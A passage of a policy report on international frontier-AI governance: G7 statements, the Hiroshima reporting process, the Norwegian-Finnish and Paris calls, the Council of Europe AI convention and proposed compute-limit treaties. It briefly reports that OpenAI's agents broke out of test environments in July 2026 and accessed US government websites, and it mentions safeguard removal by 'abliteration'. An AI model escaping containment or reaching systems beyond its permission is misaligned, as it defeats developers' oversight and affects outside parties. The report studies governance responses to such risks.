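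On the last day of the summit, 17 June, more than a dozen AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. The executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the heads of smaller firms from every other G7 country. Kirton found only one earlier G7 summit where leaders had formally met business representatives, the 2011 Deauville summit, which included a session with internet executives.

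Altman asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and impartially analyse capabilities and risks, according to Newsday (2026). Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. French President Emmanuel Macron called Washington's order "strictly nationalist", but he was glad that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous.

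The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber-defences, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). This was more urgent for the other six governments than the Hiroshima code, because they were asking the United States for access that it could withdraw overnight.

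#### What the leaders adopted

The leaders adopted nine statements, none of them devoted to AI. The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) asks finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including its effects on the financial system and jobs. It also asks a group of financial cybersecurity experts to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate".

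In a second text, the statement on protecting children online, the leaders wrote that scientific knowledge "benefits from" shared data and common methods for assessing AI models, so that researchers can measure the effect on minors' safety ("The World and Japan" Database, 2026). Bitter counts common standards for evaluating AI models among the summit's achievements in cooperation, but the leaders did not agree to create any, and the sentence does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

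Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, though their ministers had praised it less than three weeks earlier. The summit also produced no binding commitment on AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

Macron gave a more hopeful account in his closing remarks, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information on security. Ministers were to finish the work in September.

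Whether this would restrain the companies depends on who writes the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) warns that purely technical standards would mainly help the companies by sparing them from having to follow different rules in different countries. The article recommends that governments and civil society join the process and that regulators enforce the result. It compares the idea to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created and whose standards against money laundering carry penalties.

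### The autumn follow-up

On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The digital ministers met online on 20 October, but the outcome was more modest.

France published a chair's statement, which carries less weight than the joint declaration of May. It reported that members had considered ways to coordinate better, including a dedicated high-level group for serious and fast-moving developments in frontier AI. The ministers did not decide to create the group, though it would have a practical use. 春夏冬 notes that the G7 currently handles AI security through four separate channels: a digital working group, a group of cybersecurity agencies, a group of financial cyber experts and a group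 of diplomats. If a model escaped its developer's control, it is not obvious which of them would alert the others.

The October statement was more explicit about danger than the May declaration. The ministers had listed design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse in May, and the French chair added unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The incident with OpenAI's agents had occurred in July, but the statement does not give it as the reason for the change.

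Ministers also discussed steps that developers could take at every stage, including the period before release, which the first action of the 2023 code already covers. For practical help, the chair pointed to existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting system, the network of government testers and the main international and European standards bodies. Relying on existing work suits Japan, as 春夏冬 observes, because a new institution would have reopened the question of who designs and leads it.

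### Does it matter that nobody checks?

The most serious objection to the Hiroshima process is that a company can describe excellent safety practices, ignore them and stay on the list. At most, the OECD can penalize the company by removing its name and logo from a web page.

Supporters can answer that publication creates some discipline by itself. Employees, journalists and rivals can hold a company to a specific public statement it has signed, and in some countries a false statement to customers or investors is illegal whatever the OECD does. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's report of 2 October 2026 with what is publicly known about the July incident. But this works only for failures that become public, because outsiders can't distinguish a developer that quietly skipped its tests and was lucky from one that ran them.

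The other reply is that a voluntary code was quick to produce. If the G7 had insisted on inspections in 2023, it might well have spent years arguing about access to companies' secrets and published nothing. This was a good argument at the time, but it has become weaker each year because the G7 has used the time it saved to simplify the questionnaire and recruit more participants, and has not added a check on the answers. Reporting was also slower to arrive than the code itself, with the first reports appearing in April 2025, almost two years after the Hiroshima summit.

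Peer review would be a realistic next step. The testing bodies that G7 governments already run could pick a few claims from each frontier developer's report and ask for the evidence behind them. Participation would be voluntary at first, but any refusal would be public.

### China and India

China did not help negotiate the code or the reporting system, and its absence is partly deliberate. Macron said at Évian that frontier models must not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes. Newsday reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said at the lunch that democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. The G7 is an awkward venue for agreeing on AI limits with China because the group is trying to stay ahead of it.

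The G7 can still talk to countries outside the group. On 11 June 2026, its members and partners held a videoconference with China on global economic imbalances, the first such contact in more than 20 years, according to Macron. A similar call on AI incidents would not require China to join anything. But China would be talking to a bloc, and it has already complained at the Security Council about exclusive clubs.

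Outreach has worked better with India. In February 2026, the OECD and Japan co-hosted an event on the reporting system in New Delhi with the Indian technology company Infosys, which has filed a report in each of the past two years. Prime Minister Narendra Modi attended the AI discussion at Évian. But at October's ministerial meeting, India and four other guests joined only the session on protecting children, while the G7 and the OECD discussed frontier AI without them. India has therefore been welcome to apply and support the G7's rules but has had much less say in writing them.

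### The next host

The G7's presidency changes every January, and its priorities can change with it. Italy built the reporting system, Canada concentrated on adoption, and France returned to security but could not get the Hiroshima process into the leaders' texts. A company deciding whether to spend staff time on a report might reasonably wonder whether anyone will still care about it in two years.

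The process has nevertheless lasted through four presidencies, mainly because its daily work no longer depends on them. The OECD runs the register and Japan looks after the Friends Group, and both can continue this work without a new G7 declaration.

The American presidency in 2027 will be the hardest test so far of the G7's work on AI. The United States rejects global governance of AI, but it agreed to the May 2026 declaration that praised the reporting system, and American companies file many of the most important reports. It can fairly easily tolerate a voluntary scheme that requires nothing of governments. The high-level group is more vulnerable because it exists only as an option in a French chair's statement, and the next chair can leave it off the agenda.

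## Declarations by coalitions of willing states

A government that expects a veto in the Security Council, or a weak text from the G7, can write its own declaration and invite others to sign. Norway and Finland did this in September 2026 with a call for control of frontier AI. France followed in November with a declaration that both governments and AI companies signed. The United States and China were missing from both lists of signatories when the organisers published them.

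### A group that forms around a text

A coalition of the willing has no standing organisation and forms around a single text. In a club such as the G7, the same seven governments discuss many subjects, from AI to exchange rates, and any of them can remove a sentence it dislikes. The organisers of a coalition settle the text early, and a government that dislikes it stays out, which leaves the coalition with one fewer signature but the same text.

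Members of a coalition usually avoid legal duties, unlike the parties to a small treaty such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, though twenty governments might sign either kind of document. Sometimes the members state this explicitly. The UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which British and Norwegian ministers signed on 12 November 2026, ends by ruling out any rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Most declarations lack such a clause, but verbs like "call for" and "recognise" have nearly the same effect.

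### Stopping ships without a charter

The Proliferation Security Initiative shows how much a group of states can do without a treaty or an office. In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, an unflagged freighter from North Korea, and found fifteen Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen had bought them and no law forbade the sale, so the United States let the ship go.

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003. Eleven countries agreed on a short Statement of Interdiction Principles that September, and more than 100 have now endorsed it. Endorsing countries promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods to states and groups of concern, as far as existing national and international law allow.

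Existing law already lets a state search ships in its own ports, board vessels under its own flag anywhere at sea, enforce its customs and export rules, and refuse suspicious aircraft permission to fly over its territory. On the high seas, a foreign ship is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. The United States therefore negotiated boarding agreements with eleven flag states, including Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. These agreements are binding treaties, but they mostly speed up consent that the flag state could always have given. Some treat a few hours without a reply as permission.

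The results of the Proliferation Security Initiative are hard to judge because governments keep most interdictions secret. In the best-known case, in October 2003, the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts meant for Libya's nuclear programme. The Bush administration credited the initiative, but a former senior American official later said the operation had been separate from it. China has never joined, and it insisted on removing a reference to interdiction from Security Council resolution 1540 during negotiations.

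The initiative worked, as far as it did, because its members already had legal power over ports and ships that smugglers needed. A coalition on AI would have similar power over some parts of the industry. The Netherlands can refuse export licences for the machines that make advanced chips, and any country can set conditions for data centres on its territory or for models sold to its citizens. But a coalition of the Netherlands, Norway and Canada would have no legal power over a training run in Texas.

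### Four AI summits

Most coalition declarations on AI have come from a series of summits that began in 2023. The host government invites others, drafts a text and publishes the names of those that support it. No organisation runs the series, so each host can change the summit's focus.

| Summit | Who supported the declaration | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Britain's AI safety institute; an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio |
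| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of ten countries and the EU; ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety commitments by 16 companies; a network of national institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, and the EU | The United States and Britain | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary company promises on usage data and on testing in many languages |

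The signatories at Bletchley agreed that they urgently needed to understand and jointly manage AI's risks, according to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*. France named its later meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a move away from an exclusive focus on safety towards adoption of the technology. The closing declaration in Paris called for transparent and sustainable AI and for international rules, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

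The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against foreign rules that "tighten screws" on American technology companies, and the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* suggests that Washington may have read the call for inclusive AI as ideological bias. Britain thought the text said too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. A year later in New Delhi, both countries signed a declaration that was mainly about spreading AI's benefits. The United States and China have thus been able to sign the same declaration, but so far only when it restrained neither of them.

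#### What the companies promised at Seoul

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The framework has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

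METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such a framework by the end of 2025, all of them among the 20 signatories. That is a fair result for a promise nobody could enforce, but the other eight signatories still had no framework well after the deadline. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so two companies can keep the same commitment while accepting very different levels of danger.

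Governments did worse at meeting their own goals. In Seoul, ministers aimed to develop proposals for common risk thresholds with companies and researchers in time for the Paris summit, but that summit adopted none.

#### The network of institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries copied it. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these institutes. Their agreement, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), commits them to building a reliable and reproducible body of evidence for policy. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* describes the aim as "complementarity and interoperability" between the institutes' technical work. For example, if the Japanese and British institutes test a model for the same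 danger, each should be able to use the other's result.

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has since run joint tests, including one on AI agents. Its new name omits the word "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes. The network has survived the change of administration in Washington, though the American signature on many other AI texts probably would not have. Its members compare methods but have no power to demand a model from a company or delay a release.

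### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre was in close contact with other leaders by 16 September 2026 in response to public warnings from inside the AI companies, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products.

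Much of the recruiting happened by text message. Støre said that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, answered his invitation within ten minutes with "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes the result as a two-page paper from a club of Western leaders. Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb published it on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI.

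At publication the Call had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included two Finns and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The group was only partly Western, since the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore also signed, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list was open to others, and a day later it had 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

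*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes one demand of companies, one of governments and one of the UN's members.

Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Only national law can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to ask their parliaments for such a law. For signatories in the EU, the AI Act already provides part of it, requiring companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

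Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could start on all of this among themselves without waiting for the United States or China, but they set no date.

UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a Norwegian summary in which the new body would summon the states that cross the limits. The English wording is milder, since a new AI capability would trigger a meeting without any state being accused of wrongdoing.

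The leaders did not say what the thresholds would be, who would measure them or what a meeting could decide. Carney has his own proposal for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The leaders promised only to explore an institution, which probably helps explain why such different governments signed. Their promise still goes further than the G7 leaders' statements at Évian in June, which contained no plan for a supervisory body.

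### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 people at the Élysée Palace and by video. They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's president, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said the participants had agreed on three priorities: independent public assessments of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

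Reports differ on the number of signatories because the list kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies. The nine countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian list.

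Just five of the countries that launched the Call for Control are among the nine. Germany, Australia and Singapore are not.

| Who promises | What they promise | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | No deadline |
| Everyone | Evaluation results in a standard format, and a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
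| Everyone | Strict compliance with rigorous safety standards | Only standards that a national authority has set or recognised |
| Governments | Secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
| Companies | Disclosure of models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No date or required level of detail |
| Companies | Support for testing by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices |
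| Companies | Mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |

The qualifiers matter most for outside testing. A developer that decides an independent evaluation would not be appropriate can refuse it without breaking its promise. The promise must also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives evaluators narrow access has not agreed to widen it.

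The pledge to comply strictly with safety standards commits a company to more if it is based in a country whose authorities have written rules for frontier models. In the United States, the federal scheme for testing models before release is voluntary, so the pledge commits American developers to little.

The shutdown promise is firmer. It does not depend on what the developer finds appropriate, and it covers models that a company uses internally but has not released, which most AI rules leave out. It cannot cover an open-weight model that strangers have downloaded or an agent that has moved to someone else's computers. The companies acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", in which a user alters a model's files to remove its safeguards, but they promise no particular remedy for it.

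The signatories only "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They list "verification" among their urgent priorities in the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but the word is missing from the Canadian copy. They do not explain in any later paragraph who would verify anything. They recognize that the law should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but do not commit to a liability rule.

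The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026), and Amazon, xAI and all the Chinese developers are also missing from the official lists. Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu had all accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the Paris Call has the support of fewer leading developers than the Seoul commitments had two and a half years earlier.

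### When the leading developers' governments stay out

Even if every government on the two lists did all it has promised, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still train their models under American law, and DeepSeek and Moonshot under Chinese law. The signatories would know more about the risks and hear about some accidents sooner, but they would have no say in whether companies build the next model.

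Unlike the United States, China does not oppose international oversight if it happens within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). More European signatures are unlikely to change either country's position, though the Call at least makes its request to UN member states, and China accepts the UN as a venue.

Governments with the opposite aim also use coalitions. In June 2026 the State Department published an AI declaration under Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries had signed. That is more than either the Call for Control or the Paris Call had when it appeared. Signatory lists are therefore, at best, mixed evidence of where the world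 is currently heading.

#### Can company signatures make up for it?

Declarations can, to some extent, reach AI companies whose own government does not support them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, and two of the three have signed the Paris Call. A promise by OpenAI to install shutdown mechanisms applies in California whether or not the White House approves of the declaration, and no treaty could have applied to the company so quickly.

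A company cannot promise to disobey its own government, though. Anthropic obeyed the US government's June order on foreign access, and it would presumably have to obey an order not to share details of an incident with the French or Canadian government. Competition also weakens these promises, because a developer that delays a release for outside tests may lose customers to Google, which made no promises in Paris.

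Some executives have also signed a rival text. On 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies accepted a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and Trump signed it too. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A company could sign both documents without contradicting itself, because signatories of the French one support independent evaluation only as far as appropriate and in line with existing arrangements.

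#### The critics and the organisers

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it has no shared risk limits. The second criticism is serious because ministers had set out to work on such limits in 2024. Companies at Seoul at least had to name their own thresholds, which nobody had to do in Paris.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' appeals in September but wanted laws. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. He also wants companies to be liable for harm, and executives to be criminally liable when the harm is significant. He calls for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves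 itself, and says companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements should lose access to the market.

The organisers have not claimed that a declaration is enough. When an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he replied that governments have little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they have, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. Støre defends going ahead without the United States on similar grounds. He told Zeff and colleagues that while the American president talks only about beating China, some leaders have to ask where they can take responsibility.

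That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Call was a waste of time, but it does not answer Aguirre. Licensing, liability and exclusion from the market are national measures, and Canada or Norway could adopt them without American consent, just as a port state can search a ship at its own quay without anyone's permission. The real obstacle is that a small country that shut out OpenAI by itself would lose a valuable product and barely affect the company.

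Acting together would change that calculation. The Call's founding signatories include Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, and the European Commission represents a market of about 450 million people. If they jointly declared that none of them would admit a frontier model without independent testing, American developers would have a commercial reason to accept the tests, regardless of the US government's position. Such a declaration would also risk American retaliation and perhaps a long wait for the best models, which may be why neither existing declaration contains such a commitment.

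The practical follow-up has been modest so far. In their statement of 12 November, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. Incident reporting should show more clearly how much signing affects what signatories do. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in late September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-year. Having signed in Paris, the company now recognises the value of sharing "timely information" about serious incidents of this sort, and other governments will be able to see whether the next disclosure takes days or months.

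## Binding treaties made by a small group

States that want more than a declaration can negotiate a treaty among themselves without the UN's permission. The Council of Europe negotiated an AI treaty with eleven invited non-member countries. A larger coalition agreed on a landmine treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

### How a coalition binds itself

The founders choose whom to invite, so they can leave out a government they expect to obstruct the talks. Under the Vienna Convention, an international conference decides by a two-thirds majority unless the participants agree, by the same majority, on a different rule. If they choose consensus, the choice of whom to invite matters much more, because any participant can block a decision.

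Each state then signs and ratifies the treaty, which enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. If that number is low, the treaty can start early, but its first members are bound while most of their competitors are not. A higher number avoids this but may delay the treaty for years. Negotiators can also require specific states to ratify, which lets any one of them hold up the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

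States that join later usually do so by accession and must accept the existing text. Some treaties are open to any state, while others require an invitation. Members can withhold an invitation from a state they expect to cheat, but one member may also block an applicant over an unrelated dispute.

### What outsiders owe

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty gives a third state, meaning one that is not a party, neither duties nor rights unless that state agrees. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on a duty only if the parties intended this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Suppose twenty governments sign a treaty that says nobody in the world may train a model above a certain size. If a company in a twenty-first country trains one, the twenty have no legal claim under their treaty against that country's government.

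The rule protects outsiders from legal duties but not from pressure to join. A treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat or use of force. Some governments at the Vienna conference wanted economic pressure to void a treaty too, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A coalition can therefore impose economic costs on states that stay outside the treaty, as long as each measure is lawful.

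### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's member governments ordered the drafting of an AI treaty after a preparatory committee reported in December 2021. They admitted the EU and countries that shared the organisation's values to the negotiations. Council of Europe (2024), the official explanatory report, lists eleven such countries: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China and India did not take part, and the organisation had expelled Russia in March 2022. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

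#### What it requires

The convention works mainly through national law. Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit. The national government would have to make sure a rejected applicant could learn enough about the system to contest the decision, and could complain to an authority. It would also have to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

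Governments that join the convention must have measures to identify, prevent and monitor AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These include testing a system before its first use, but only "where appropriate". Each government must also consider whether to ban uses it finds incompatible with those values. It must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors, and the convention gives no court the power to rule on a breach.

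Many of the convention's duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough. According to the explanatory report, even guidance with no legal force can count as a measure. The convention also creates no new human rights. A country with strong privacy and equality laws might have to change very little.

#### What it leaves out

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a blanket exemption.

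For frontier AI, the exemption for research may matter more. The convention does not cover systems that developers have not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some of the most serious dangers arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026. A government could argue that the convention covers such tests, but it would have to show that they could affect one of those three values, and an escape alone would not be enough.

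Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed three such declarations. Norway will apply the full rules to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A party can change its declaration at any time.

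PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to include private actors. It welcomed the finished draft but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubted that anyone could enforce them, according to SecurityWeek.

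The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection during drafting. This is better evidence than the campaigners' complaints because she compares the final text with what negotiators had considered earlier rather than with an ideal treaty.

#### Where it stands

The convention was not in force in late 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026), but in October the Dutch list still showed only one ratification, by the EU. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

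The convention needs four more ratifications to reach the required five, and at least three must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. No EU country has signed separately, so the missing three will probably come from the fifteen members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if enough of them ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027, because there is a waiting period of at least three months.

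Only five of the eleven outside negotiators have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. If the drafters meant the flexible wording to win over reluctant governments, it has helped persuade some to sign but almost none to consent to be bound.

The convention is meant to offer the world a common framework, but countries that did not help write it, such as Kenya and India, cannot join until it is in force. They will then need an invitation and the consent of every party. According to a guide by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office, applicants normally start with a letter from their foreign minister, invitations expire after five years, and new parties from outside the organisation must help pay for monitoring.

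### The ban on landmines

In the mid-1990s, governments discussed anti-personnel mines in Geneva while reviewing a UN convention on conventional weapons. Any participant could block a decision, and the talks ended in May 1996 with tighter restrictions but no ban. That October, Canada hosted governments that favoured a ban in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

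Austria drafted the text, and the final conference met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other delegations refused, and the United States stayed out. In December, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, which it did in March 1999. Any state can accede, and more than 160 eventually became parties, but Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States never joined. States later made the nuclear ban treaty in a similar way.

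#### Did it change the conduct of non-parties?

Some countries outside the mine ban treaty behave as if part of it applied to them. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. China has stopped exporting them and regularly votes for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty. The legal trade in these mines has almost disappeared. According to the Landmine Monitor, a survey published by campaigners for the ban, only about a dozen countries still make mines or reserve the right to, compared with more than 50 before the treaty. However, most of the countries that stopped had joined the treaty, so the fall in producers is weak evidence of how outsiders behave.

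It is also hard to attribute American restraint to the treaty. Congress halted exports of mines in 1992, five years before the Oslo conference, and the same public campaign may have led to both the halt and the treaty. Countries outside the treaty have used mines when they wanted them badly enough. Myanmar's army has laid them for decades, and Russia has laid them on an enormous scale in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024, the United States agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty and had promised never to acquire them.

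Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland responded to the war by giving notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty allows a country to withdraw with six months' notice, unless it is already at war. On this evidence, the ban probably influenced outsiders that had little need for mines but did little to restrain those that thought their security depended on them.

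That is discouraging for a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China, both of which treat AI as central to their power. The landmine coalition's members also had weapons of their own to give up, and destroying more than 50 million stockpiled mines was worthwhile whatever Russia did. An AI coalition without the two leading countries would have very few frontier models to restrain.

### Two drafts for frontier AI

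Two published proposals would use a treaty to control frontier AI itself. Both set limits by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. More compute usually produces a more capable model, and inspectors can look for the chips that supply it.

| | November 2025 draft | March 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Above the main threshold | Training is forbidden | Training continues under strict oversight |
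| Who is in charge | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | An international network of AI safety institutes |
| What they would check | Chips, data centres and research | Models, information security and company governance |
| What would stop a project | Its size, or forbidden research | A finding that its risks are unacceptable |

#### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

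*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposes an agreement that starts with the United States and China, neither of which joined the landmine treaty. The researchers estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years. The two governments would therefore have to found the agreement and then bring in nearly every other country.

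The Executive Council could later admit other countries with power over AI or its supply chain, but it is meant to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The United States and China could also gather their own intelligence on each other, since neither would trust an international inspector completely.

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to operate in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips.

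Better algorithms could still produce more capable models below the limit, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. Compliance with this restriction would be much harder to verify than the location of chips, because a few researchers can test an idea with little equipment. The drafters suggest interviews and whistleblower protections.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its figures guesses and suggests that such details might belong outside the treaty. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, each country agrees separately with the UN's nuclear agency on inspections. A similar arrangement for AI would let governments update a threshold without another round of ratifications.

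The drafters concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. They offer a staged version that leads up to the full halt. A quarrel between the council's two members, over Taiwan for instance, could paralyse it. Other countries would have to accept inspections under rules they had no vote on.

#### A pause that depends on evidence

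The conditional AI safety treaty would let AI development continue until safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable, including the risk of losing control of AI, and would then pause it. The proposal began as a magazine article in 2024 (Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*). The full version, by Scholefield and colleagues, would give an international network of these institutes the authority to order the pause, an authority today's network lacks.

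A government that doubts the danger could accept this treaty more easily than an immediate halt, because it would be agreeing only to act on a future finding. But that finding would require reliable tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing is immature. They cite Britain's AI institute, which said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

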